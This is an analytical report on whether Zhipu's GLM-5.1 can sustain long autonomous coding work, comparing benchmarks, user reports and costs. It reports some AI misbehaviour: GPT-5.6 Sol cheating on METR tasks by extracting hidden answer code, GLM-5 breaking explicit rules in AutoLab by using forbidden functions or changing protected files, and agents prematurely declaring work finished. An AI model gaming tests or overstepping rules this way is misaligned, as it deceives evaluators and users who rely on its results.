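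The same proportional increase in human task time doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. If Zhipu's progression from 3 minutes to 30 minutes to eight hours referred to human task time, the first jump would be fairly easy and the second much harder. But these figures are run times, so we can infer little about difficulty from them.

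METR also cautions that its tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are cleaner than most paid work. An eight-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in eight hours, and someone who already knows the project may need less time. Horizons vary between fields. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity. The study put Opus 4.6's horizon at about three hours, a quarter of METR's figure.

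Cheating can make a time-horizon estimate almost meaningless. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert gives the resulting horizons as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

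### Horizons by November 2026

METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR published on 20 November, concludes that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Metavert reports that, in METR's earlier fit to models since 2023, horizons double about every 129 days. At that rate, they would have grown about 3.4-fold between GLM-5.1's release and the November report. Even if GLM-5.1 had an eight-hour horizon in April, it would probably be well behind the leading models now.

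Progress is easier to see on work with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, though the newest models came closer to the required standard than those from a year earlier.

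Everyday work may be harder still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Horizons estimated from the models' general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for work inside Google. These figures are extrapolations, not METR measurements, and, as Naam discusses, some of the work given to the agents may have been impossible. But a gap that large is a good reason not to treat eight hours on a benchmark as eight hours of an employee's work.

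## Independent benchmarks of long autonomous work

METR hasn't measured GLM-5.1, but other researchers outside Zhipu have tested it or related models on tasks that take an agent an hour or more. They gave many models the same tasks and time limit, which Zhipu did only in its GPU test. None of these researchers repeated Zhipu's demonstrations.

### Two tasks out of 46

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 46 tasks, with a 90-minute limit per task. GLM-5.1 and 13 of the other models used the same harness, Terminus-2. Several of the researchers work at Tencent, a competitor of Zhipu, but Tencent's model Hy3 passed only one task, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

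The agent works only by typing commands in a terminal. In many of the tasks, it has to find and repair the faults in a deliberately broken project, such as a program that should detect heatwaves in climate data. Other tasks include reproducing an experiment from a published paper and playing chess against a program stronger than any human. In one task, which is very close to Zhipu's database run, the agent builds a vector search service from scratch and keeps improving its recall and speed. The 15 models averaged less than half of the available points on this task.

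Each task consists of several subtasks, and the agent gets partial credit:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here r is the score on a subtask, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. If a task has four equally weighted subtasks and the agent completes two, gets 60% of the third and fails the fourth, then R = (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.65. A task counts as passed when R is at least 0.95.

The agent can run a few simple tests itself, but most of the points come from hidden tests with harder inputs, such as missing values, renamed fields and rotated images. An agent that stops as soon as the visible tests pass will therefore score badly.

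GLM-5.1 passed two tasks, or 4.3%, which is also the average for all 15 models. The best model in the July results, GPT-5.5, passed seven (15.2%). The mean rewards below count partial credit and come from *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by some of the same researchers on training terminal agents. A round is one message of commands from the model and the terminal's output.

| Model | Tasks passed | Mean reward | Rounds per task | Minutes per task |
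|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 30.7% | 321 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 27.9% | 148 | 85.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2 | 26.7% | 120 | 92.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1 | 31.6% | 195 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27.2% | 302 | 79.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 25.5% | 188 | 92.5 |

With one attempt per task, a difference of one or two passes could easily be chance. The mean reward is more informative because it uses all 46 results, and GLM-5.2 had the higher mean even though it passed fewer tasks than GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1's two passes account for at most 2 of the roughly 12.3 points it earned. It usually made some progress on the other 44 tasks, but averaged only about 0.23 on them.

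The scores are low partly because the researchers, while building the benchmark, repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro for 90 minutes at a time and adjusted the tasks until they were hard enough. GLM-5.1's pass rate of 4.3% is therefore useful for comparing it with other models, among which it ranks in the middle, but it doesn't mean that GLM-5.1 would fail 96% of the long tasks a user might give it.

GLM-5.1 does much better on shorter tasks. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists it at 58.7%, working in Claude Code. (Zhipu's own figure for the earlier version 2.0 was 66.5% until zRzRzRzRzRzRzR, a contributor to the model's files on Hugging Face, changed it to 69.0%.) Most attempts at version 2.0 took less than 20 minutes. The tasks and the harness also differ between the benchmarks, so the drop from 58.7% to 4.3% can't be attributed to length alone. But skill at short tasks is a poor guide to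 performance on the longer benchmark. Yang and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.6 below GLM-5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 51.5%, but well above it on the long tasks, with a mean reward of 37.3%.

### How the runs ended

Across all models, 660 of the 690 runs failed. In 518 of these, the agent was still working when the 90 minutes ran out. In another 124, the agent stopped by itself, and in the remaining 18, the harness or a service it relied on broke down.

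GLM-5.1's runs averaged 92.6 minutes, the longest average of the 15 and slightly above the limit, presumably because the measured time included some waiting at the end. Very few of its runs can have stopped early, so nearly all of its failures were probably timeouts.

The timed-out runs had an average reward of only 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model, so a timeout doesn't mean that the agent was about to finish. Almost every model in the test, including those that passed nothing, could keep issuing commands for an hour and a half. This fits Zhipu's remark that keeping a model running isn't difficult, and it makes run time a very weak sign of ability.

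The 124 runs in which the agent stopped by itself are more useful for judging self-evaluation. Li and colleagues call such a stop a *false finish* if the reward had reached at least 0.75 but the hidden tests still showed faults, and they counted 14 of them. GLM-5.2, for example, stopped at 0.90 on a task about the private purchase of an education company, which required it to rebuild financial models and give exact figures. On a legal task with about 600 documents, seven models stopped between 0.80 and 0.87 with roughly 20 minutes left.

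The researchers conclude that agents overestimate how complete their work is and check it too little. That is probably right, but the legal task may also contain a requirement that is hard to notice, since seven models stopped at nearly the same point. A person might have stopped there too. The other 110 early stops had lower rewards, so it is harder to tell whether the agent believed it had finished or had run out of ideas.

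### What 90 minutes can't show

GLM-5.1 took about 46 seconds per round in this test, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5 and 16 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it got only 120 rounds per task, the fewest of any model. In Zhipu's desktop run it averaged 24 seconds per step, a pace that would have given it about 225 rounds here. Some of the difference may come from the server, so the benchmark measures both the model's ability and how fast its host delivered the text.

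In the database run, which is Zhipu's best evidence, GLM-5.1 made its first big jump after roughly 800 tool calls. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench's limit of 120 rounds might have ended that run before the jump, even if each round contained several commands.

A 90-minute run also avoids much of the problem of limited memory. GLM-5.1 used 5.84 million tokens per task, or about 49,000 per round, counting the history that the harness sends again in every round. If the history grew steadily, it would have reached about 97,000 tokens by the end, less than half of the model's context window. At the same rate, an eight-hour run would fill the window after a little over three hours, and the harness would then have to condense or discard earlier work. A 90-minute result therefore doesn't show whether GLM-5.1 can cope with that or use a longer run well.

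In October, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised the time limit to three hours and had the hidden tests score the work every 30 minutes. It also fixed faults in the old tasks and added 31 new ones. In most of the new tasks, the agent sees examples of what a scientific program does and has to write a program that behaves the same way on hidden cases.

The results don't include GLM-5.1, but they cover two of its successors. GLM-5.3, which came out in August, passed 12 of the 77 tasks (15.6%) and finished sixth of 15 models. GLM-5.2 did worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 37 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32, and the open-weight Kimi K3 passed 17. Because the tasks and the limit changed, GLM-5.3's 15.6% can't be compared with GLM-5.1's 4.3% to measure progress.

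Of all the tasks that any model solved, 42% were solved after the first hour and 21% after the second. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 13th instead of eighth. A slow model like GLM-5.1 could plausibly have gained from the longer limit too.

Late success can come from slow steps as well as long persistence, though. Hunyuan hy4 typically solved a task in 58 steps, ten fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but each step took more than two minutes, so its late successes reflect slow steps more than persistence. GPT-6 Astra's curve flattens early because nearly all of its successes came in the first hour. Zhipu plotted its database run by iteration, which avoids mistaking a slow server for late progress, but a flat curve can still mean either that a model is stuck or that it is done.

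Improvement over three hours was also common. Even among unsolved runs, every model's average reward was higher after three hours than after one. In 181 runs, the reward rose by more than 0.05 after the first hour. By October, continued progress in the third hour was therefore normal for a leading model. It is harder to determine how much progress a model makes and whether it leads to a finished result.

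### When the agent says it is finished

In the second version of the benchmark, the harness runs the hidden tests when an agent says it is finished, and sends the agent back to continue if the work fails. This is similar to Zhipu's desktop loop, except that hidden tests check the work.

GPT-6 Astra first declared a task finished after a median of 7 minutes. On tasks it never solved, it declared itself finished 24 times on average. GLM-5.3 was among the models that often waited 1.5 to 2.5 hours before their first declaration and made far fewer declarations.

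Overall, 92% of these declarations came from runs that never passed. Agents that keep failing inflate this share because they get many more chances to be wrong. If one agent declares itself finished 24 times and fails every time, while another does so once and succeeds, 96% of the declarations are wrong although half of the agents finished the job. An early declaration also isn't necessarily a sign of bad judgment in this harness. It has little downside for the agent and gets its work checked, so a model may do well by declaring often.

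For the desktop run, this means that a harness that keeps the agent working after it reports being finished can hide poor self-evaluation, because the agent continues whether or not its judgment was right. Only a separate score shows whether the agent stopped too soon, or would have if allowed.

### AutoLab and the value of persistence

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to Zhipu's central claim. Its benchmark, AutoLab, has 36 tasks that each give the agent a working but poorly performing program and 2 to 12 hours to improve it. The tasks include speeding up a sorting program, solving puzzles that depend on one key insight, training small language models and writing GPU kernels. The researchers gave each of 17 models three attempts at every task.

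For most speed tasks, AutoLab uses a logarithmic score:

s = ½ × log(baseline ÷ result) ÷ log(baseline ÷ reference)

The baseline is the starting program's run time, and the reference is the run time of a human-written solution that the agent never sees. Matching the reference run time scores 0.5, and the maximum score is 1. Because the score is logarithmic, halving the run time earns the same number of points whether the program is slow or already fast.

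In one task, the agent had two hours to speed up a version of flash attention, a method of computing attention in small blocks, on a single processor thread. The starting program took about 750 milliseconds and the human reference took 100. The formula gives these scores:

| Run time | Speedup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 750 ms (baseline) | 1× | 0 |
| 100 ms (human reference) | 7.5× | 0.50 |
| 80 ms | 9.4× | 0.56 |
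| 50 ms | 15× | 0.67 |
| 18 ms | 42× | 0.93 |

In its best attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 18 milliseconds after 44 iterations in about 40 minutes. GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 50 to 80 milliseconds and then stopped improving. GPT-5.4 made very little progress, and Grok 4.20 ran the benchmark only once before stopping. Qwen3.6-Plus found a better solution than the one it submitted but discarded it because it misclassified the solution as a rule violation.

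The AutoLab case supports what Zhipu says about GLM-5. Researchers with no stake in GLM-5.1 saw its predecessor improve quickly and then stall while Opus 4.6 kept improving. Although it stalled, GLM-5 still beat the human reference. AutoLab didn't include GLM-5.1, so the case can't show whether Zhipu fixed the problem.

Over all 36 tasks, Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.50 and GLM-5 0.43. GLM-5 finished fifth among the 11 main models, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.36. Its average rises to 0.55 if only the best of its three attempts at each task is counted.

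GLM-5 also broke explicit rules in four of its attempts, for instance by using a forbidden function or changing a protected file. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often. AutoLab scores these attempts zero, but a user who doesn't check for violations would notice only that the program runs faster.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of success is persistence in testing and editing, not the quality of the first attempt. Models that took more steps and used more of their time generally scored higher. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often stopped after very little exploration, with most of their time left.

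That correlation could partly run the other way, since a model may keep working because it still has good ideas to try. The correlation also has exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with a median of only 12 steps, compared with 57 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro often used up its time without submitting anything. In 9 of its 12 attempts at GPU tasks, it took fewer than ten actions because it spent the time on very long chains of reasoning, so those runs were long but included very little testing.

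### The same models in three harnesses

A better test of whether persistence causes success would be to make a model more persistent and see whether it succeeds more often. Xu and colleagues came close to this when they ran four models in three harnesses on 25 of the tasks.

The default harness was Terminus-2, and the other two were pi-mono, which is lightweight, and mini-swe-agent with a new system prompt. The researchers wrote the prompt because models in the original version of mini-swe-agent submitted too early. In it, they told the agent to test after every change, to go back and try something else if the result got worse, and not to "submit at first pass". These are many of the habits that Zhipu attributes to GLM-5.1.

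| Model | pi-mono | Terminus-2 | mini-swe-agent with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.21–0.27 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.21–0.27 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

(The Terminus-2 scores here combine the published averages for the two groups of tasks. The MiMo and GPT-5.4 scores in the last column add the published change to that result.)

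Kimi K2.6's score differed by 0.43 between harnesses with no change to the model, which is more than the 0.25 gap between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 on the whole benchmark. GPT-5.4 looks twice as good as Kimi K2.6 in pi-mono, but Kimi K2.6 comes out ahead in mini-swe-agent. Testing the two models in only one harness could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which is better at long optimisation.

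Most of the increase in score probably came from the agent doing more work. An attempt by Kimi K2.6 cost about five times as much in mini-swe-agent as in pi-mono because the agent went through many more iterations. The researchers changed the harness and the prompt together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Either change would be enough for a company that wants to show a model working for hours.

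Persistence also depends on the model, not only on the harness. GPT-5.4 got slightly worse under the prompt that helped the others so much, so models differ in how much they benefit from being encouraged to continue. Training can also make a model more persistent. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on terminal tasks to train a model that averaged 31.5 turns per task. Afterwards it averaged 94.4 turns, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

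On the hardest tasks in that benchmark, however, the score rose only from 30% to 33%. On six tasks that it failed, the trained model took 164 to 473 turns before running out of time. Training for persistence alone can produce a model that spends hours on a task it can't solve. Yang and colleagues conclude that longer interaction helps only when the agent can also diagnose problems, recover from them and decide when to stop.

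Persistence is therefore better described as a property of a model in a particular harness. AutoLab shows that the harness's effect can be as large as the spread of scores across a whole leaderboard. For Zhipu's database and desktop runs, this is a stronger reason to doubt the model's own persistence than the mere possibility that the loop helped.

### A vending machine and programs that play games

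Vending-Bench 2 has an agent run a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock and setting prices, and scores it on the money it has at the end. GLM-5.1 finished with $5,634, according to *GLM-5.1 Excels in Long-Horizon Agentic Coding*, a summary of Zhipu's announcement. That is 27% more than the $4,432 Zhipu reported for GLM-5 in February. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,018, 42% more than GLM-5.1.

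An outside company designed this benchmark, but Zhipu published the scores. They suggest that GLM-5.1 is better than its predecessor at staying consistent over many decisions, though it ranks behind Opus 4.6, as it does in the GPU test. The scores provide little evidence about the eight-hour claim, because the simulated year is neither the agent's run time nor the time a person would need. Running a small business also seldom requires the agent to abandon one method and build a new one.

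Soon after the release, the benchmark maker Gertlabs reported less favourable early results on Hacker News, with GLM-5.1 doing better in one-shot tests than in agentic ones. Gertlabs mainly tests models by having them write programs that play games. In the one-shot tests, the model has to produce the program in one go, while in the agentic tests it works in a harness where it can use tools and revise.

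The Gertlabs result is the opposite of what one would expect from a model that Zhipu released for long autonomous work. It is an early result from one benchmark, and AutoLab gives good reason to be cautious about it, since a different harness might have reversed it. In AutoLab, GPT-5.4 had the strongest one-shot reasoning and was the one model that gained nothing from the more persistent harness. GLM-5.1 may have been in a similar position at Gertlabs, or it may get worse as its history grows, which would be a much more serious problem for an eight-hour run.

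### Agreement and conflict with Zhipu's tests

The outside benchmarks differ from Zhipu's demonstrations in what the agent could know about its own progress:

| Test | Limit | What the agent could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's database run | No fixed number of turns | The score itself |
| Zhipu's GPU test | 1,200 turns per problem | Speed and correctness |
| Zhipu's desktop run | 8 hours | No score |
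| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 90 minutes | A few simple tests |
| AutoLab | 2 to 12 hours | A local version of the score |

On tasks where the agent can measure nearly everything that counts, the independent results fit Zhipu's quite well. Opus 4.6 clearly outperforms GLM-5 in both AutoLab and the GPU test, and GLM-5's progress levels off in both. These results support Zhipu's description of the problem it set out to solve.

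GLM-5.1 doesn't stand out on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where the important tests are hidden. It did slightly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released the same month, and about as well as Kimi K2.6. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that GLM-5.1 was unusually good among open models at sustaining long work. The short time limit and GLM-5.1's slow rounds partly explain its result, but Kimi K2.6 was nearly as slow, at 30 seconds per round.

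The type of task may matter more than the time. An agent that repairs a broken climate analysis has to suspect a fault that no visible test reveals. In the three-hour version of the benchmark, eight of the nine tasks on which no model scored above 0.2 were repair tasks of this kind. This weakness fits Zhipu's own list of unsolved problems, which has reliable self-evaluation at the top.

AutoLab would be the easiest place to test the remaining part of Zhipu's claim. Its tasks and harness are public, and GLM-5 has already attempted each of the 36 tasks three times. Running GLM-5.1 in the same harness, on the same hardware, would show whether it improves on the 50 to 80 milliseconds at which GLM-5 stopped.

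## Reports from users, cost and later products

Programmers have used GLM-5.1 on their own projects since its release, in many harnesses and on many companies' servers. Their reports cover ordinary work that benchmarks leave out. But the programmers disagree sharply, and none of the reports below describes an unattended eight-hour run.

### The first week of use

VentureBeat collected mostly favourable reactions to GLM-5.1. One developer found it more reliable than other models and spent less time rewriting prompts. Another trusted it with complex projects from planning to execution. A user from Crypto Economy News reported finishing a week's machine-learning work in two days. That is much longer than one eight-hour run, so this user was probably directing the model along the way. VentureBeat doesn't name the users or explain how they compared the models.

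The launch discussion on Hacker News is more specific, and another copy of the thread adds some replies:

| Commenter | Set-up | Report |
|---|---|---|
| DeathArrow | Pro subscription, OpenCode harness | A pleasure to use; planned to cancel a rival subscription |
| clark1013 | Not given | Replaced GPT-5.4 for a few days without trouble |
| alex7o | Not given | Better TypeScript code than Opus; sometimes incoherent in long sessions, but several passed 200,000 tokens without trouble |
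| unicornfinder | Pro subscription | Excellent up to about 100,000 tokens, unusable beyond |
| bigyabai | OpenCode harness | Often gibberish past 128,000 tokens, until the user condensed the history |
| RickHull | Lite subscription | Went in circles, reversed its own decisions, inserted Chinese characters |

One subscriber on the middle plan waited more than 50 minutes for a three-line change to a web page's styling, according to a third copy of the thread. The connection kept timing out during tool calls, which left damaged files.

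Users who complain about long sessions roughly agree on the length at which problems start, and Zhipu's researchers saw GLM-5's accuracy fall at similar lengths. The sessions beyond 200,000 tokens may not contradict this, because alex7o's harness may have condensed the history to fit GLM-5.1's context window of 202,752 tokens. Condensing it at 100,000 tokens, as unicornfinder recommends, keeps the model coherent but more than doubles the number of summaries in a long run.

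The benchmark maker Gertlabs also suspected that long histories were hurting GLM-5.1's performance, and that Zhipu had trained the model too heavily on standard tools, so that it adapted poorly to unfamiliar ones. If the second suspicion is right, someone using Claude Code and someone using a home-made harness could reach opposite conclusions about the model.

### Twenty minutes on a checklist app

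Povilas Korop, who makes videos about AI coding, gave GLM-5.1 one prompt with 16 tasks that together described a web application for filling in checklists, with saved progress, a dashboard and a PDF report. The model worked for 20 minutes without help and delivered a working application, according to *GLM-5.1 Builds Laravel App in 20 Mins Despite Hiccups*, a summary of his video.

GLM-5.1's tests failed repeatedly at first because it had used the wrong syntax and interface components that didn't exist. It fixed one fault at a time until all 11 tests passed, but it gave up on radio buttons and used a drop-down list instead. That switch is a small example of the behaviour Zhipu describes, a change of approach in response to a test result, but it made the application slightly worse to use. Claude Opus 4.6 got the radio buttons to work and finished the job in six minutes.

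Korop then had Opus review GLM-5.1's code. Opus listed 15 issues in three minutes, including missing checks on user input and a dashboard that loaded far more data than it needed. The 11 tests had caught none of these.

The test shows that GLM-5.1 can repair its own errors on a realistic small job, but it lasted 20 minutes, about 4% of eight hours. Korop also ran GLM-5.1 through the intermediary OpenRouter in the editor VS Code, and Opus in Claude Code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between the models.

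### Weak model, compressed model or overloaded server?

RickHull blamed quantisation, which here means storing the model's weights in fewer bits. Another Hacker News commenter pointed to a quantised version of 361 gigabytes, about a quarter of the full size. A host could serve such a version much more cheaply, at the risk of more errors. Zhipu publishes a version with one byte per parameter instead of two, so some compression would be normal.

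Subscribers had the same suspicion about GLM-5. Tabbit summarises a Reddit discussion from around February in which heavy users reported reasoning loops and incoherent answers, and thought Zhipu was sending their requests to a lighter model. Other users blamed the length of the history.

Zhipu later offered a third explanation. In a post that traeai's *Scaling Pain* (2026) dates to 30 April, the company discussed garbled output, repetition and rare characters that users of GLM-5 models had seen in complex agent tasks. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary, reports that the company handles hundreds of millions of agent calls a day and attributed the faults to serving the model under heavy load. The symptoms are close to those RickHull described, so a server fault may explain some of what users blamed on compression or a weak model.

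None of this rules out compression on the cheaper plans. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware could run the same long sessions on the full model and on a subscription, and compare the results. Without that comparison, a report of gibberish shows that it happened in one set-up, but not how common it is or whether the weights caused it.

Hosts also differ in speed. One version of OpenRouter's Z.ai page for GLM-5.1 lists eleven hosts, which generate between 30 and 106 tokens per second. Writing 500,000 tokens would take 4.6 hours on the slowest host and 1.3 hours on the fastest, so two users can get very different amounts of work from the same eight hours.

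### What an eight-hour run would cost

Zhipu hasn't published the cost of its demonstrations, so any figure is an extrapolation. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, GLM-5.1 used 5.84 million tokens in an average of 92.6 minutes. At the same rate, eight hours would take about 30 million tokens.

Nearly all of these are input tokens from the re-sent history. Hosts charge less for input they have recently processed and cached. At launch, Zhipu's prices per million tokens were $1.40 for input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output.

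| Assumption | Cost of 30 million tokens |
|---|---|
| All input at the full price | $42 |
| All input at the cached price | $8 |
| Average input price at OpenRouter's busiest host ($0.41) | $12 |

The last row is the most realistic, since about 87% of the input at that host came from the cache. A model that writes 42 tokens per second without a break for eight hours produces 1.2 million output tokens, which add about $5 to the cost. The total would then be roughly $13 to $18.

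That is probably too low for a real eight-hour run, because the history in a 90-minute run stays fairly short. At the benchmark's pace, an eight-hour run would have about 620 rounds. If the history averaged 100,000 tokens per round, the run would use 62 million tokens and cost about twice as much.

The video summary puts the cost of Korop's test at $0.215 but also describes it as about half of the $4 that the editor displayed, so the decimal point is probably misplaced and the real figure was $2.15. At that rate, eight hours would cost roughly $52.

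Li and colleagues estimate that GLM-5.1 cost $5.46 per benchmark task, or 93 cents per million tokens, which is less than it would cost at Zhipu's launch price. They used list prices from June and charged all input at the full rate, so caching can't explain the difference, but a cheaper host can. OpenRouter lists one at $0.90 per million input tokens and $2.90 per million output tokens. A task would cost $5.46 at those prices if about 100,000 of its tokens were output, or 850 per round, which is plausible. It would cost at least $6.13 at the $1.05 input price that OpenRouter showed in May.

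The researchers' figure for GLM-5.2, $11.93 for 8.43 million tokens, does fit the input price of $1.40 per million tokens cited by llm-d, a project for serving large models. They therefore probably used a discount host's price for GLM-5.1 and the standard price for GLM-5.2.

Subscribers pay a fixed fee for a usage quota. At launch, the fee ranged from $27 to $216 a quarter. GLM-5.1 used the quota at three times the standard rate between 14:00 and 18:00 Beijing time, which is 8:00 to noon in Central European summer time. *GLM-5.1 Excels in Long-Horizon Agentic Coding* indicates that the rate was double at other hours, but a promotion cut it to the standard rate until the end of April. During the promotion, an eight-hour run started at 10:00 Beijing time would have used twice as much quota as the same run started at 18:00.

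### What a person still has to do

Someone has to define an acceptable result before the run starts. The documentation that Nous Research provides for its Hermes agent divides this into five parts. For the program that looks for duplicate customer records, a user might write:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The program checks 100,000 records in under three seconds |
| Verification | It finds every known duplicate in the test file |
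| Constraints | The output format and the test file stay the same |
| Boundaries | The agent works only in this project's folder |
| When to stop and ask | The agent needs new software or a change to the database |

According to the documentation, the agent often stops too early or carries on endlessly if it lacks such a definition. For runs of several hours with its coding agent Codex, OpenAI similarly recommends a clear target and a way to test progress towards it.

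The user also has to decide what the agent may do without approval. According to a guide by the software company Verdent, the strictest setting in ZCode, Zhipu's own coding tool, requires approval for every edit and command. A looser setting lets the agent edit files freely but still requires approval for commands. The agent waits whenever it needs approval, so an overnight run depends on the user granting broad permission in advance.

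Giving that permission is much safer in an isolated copy of the project that has no passwords, customer data or access to live systems. GLM-5 broke explicit rules in four of its AutoLab attempts, so a written instruction alone is weak protection.

Users also need a plan for interruptions. *How to Use ZCode with GLM-5.2* (Dai, 2026) gives the example of someone who starts a long task from a phone, loses the connection and doesn't know what state the agent is in. The guide covers monitoring the run, stepping in when the agent strays and reviewing the result before accepting it.

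Reviewing the agent's code can take longer than the run. If the agent writes 3,000 lines overnight and a person reads 300 an hour, the review takes ten hours. At $50 an hour, it costs $500, roughly thirty times as much as the run.

Skipping it is risky even when the work looks nearly complete. In the October version of their paper, which covers 17 models, Li and colleagues counted 50 runs that passed and 90 that scored between 0.75 and 0.95. Almost two thirds of the runs that scored at least 0.75 therefore failed.

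A reviewer can save time by first checking that the agent did not change the tests, then running the program on data the agent had not used. A second model can look for common faults, as Opus did for Korop in three minutes, but a person still has to decide which of the 15 issues matter.

### A longer memory in GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June and published its weights three days later, as Willison (2026) reported in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. The main change for long runs was a context window of 1 million tokens, five times as large as GLM-5.1's, so an agent can keep hours of work in context before the harness has to condense anything.

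A larger context window helps only if the model stays coherent as the window fills, and users of GLM-5.1 had complained that it did not. Zhipu acknowledged this difficulty at the launch, writing, "A 1M context is easy to claim, but much harder to keep reliable," according to The Decoder.

Using the longer context is also expensive. If the history averaged 500,000 tokens over 620 rounds, the run would use 310 million tokens and cost about $81 even at GLM-5.1's cached price. To reduce computation, Zhipu changed how the model selects the earlier text it attends to. Its page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* reports a 2.9-fold reduction in computation per token at the full context length.

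### The loop becomes a product

*Zhipu AI's new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhipu introduced ZCode as a harness for GLM-5.2 on 1 July. The company formally launched its Goal function on 11 August, although Dai's guide had described a version of it in June.

With ZCode's Goal feature, the user states a target that ZCode can check. The agent divides the task, edits code, and runs commands and tests. ZCode uses the files, command output and test results to judge whether the agent has reached the target, and starts another round if it hasn't. 第一财经's *智谱宣布ZCode全面升级，四大新功能上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that a panel shows the progress, time and result of each round. The same update brought helper agents, remote control and tasks that run at off-peak times.

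This is much like the loop in the desktop demonstration, except that the user now supplies the test of success. It works well for a specific goal such as "all tests pass" and poorly for a vague one such as "make the desktop better", so it avoids the problem of self-evaluation without solving it. Unlike in the vector database run, the agent can stop once it meets the target. If the target is three seconds, it can stop at 2.9 even when a better method would take half a second.

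Other companies offer much the same function. According to Anthropic's documentation, a model in Claude Code checks after every turn whether the agent has met the user's condition, and can also end the run if it judges the condition impossible. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also limits its version by budget.

### GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4

GLM-5.3, which Zhipu introduced on 14 August, has the same base model as GLM-5.2. In the model card *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu attributes all of the model's gains, including a 50% improvement on the company's own coding benchmark, to further training. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that some of the training exercises took days. Other AI agents built the practice environments, and a "judge agent" checked that the exercises were solvable.

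As a side effect of the extra training, the model got better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Zhipu writes that this skill grew faster than the company expected. This makes it more important to restrict what an unattended agent can access.

GLM-5.4 became available to subscribers on 23 November. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) lists support for images, which the main versions of GLM-5.1 through GLM-5.3 lacked. An agent building a desktop could now use a screenshot to check how the desktop looked.

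GLM-5.4 is also Zhipu's first "Loop Transformer", a name unrelated to the agent's loop of testing and revising. *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026) gives Zhipu's explanation that a group of layers runs several times for each token, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. This might improve each decision in a long run, but *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* (송, 2026) reports that the published benchmark figures cover only a test model with 30 billion parameters, while the full model has about 750 billion. *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Zhipu opened general API access on 2 December at the previous model's price. Zhipu also promised to publish the weights after work on safety.

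### Where GLM-5.1 is still available

The hosting company Doubleword retired GLM-5.1 on 30 October and recommends GLM-5.3 as its replacement. In late November, OpenRouter still listed seven hosts for GLM-5.1, including Zhipu, with input prices from $0.90 per million tokens. Zhipu's repository page still links to the weights.
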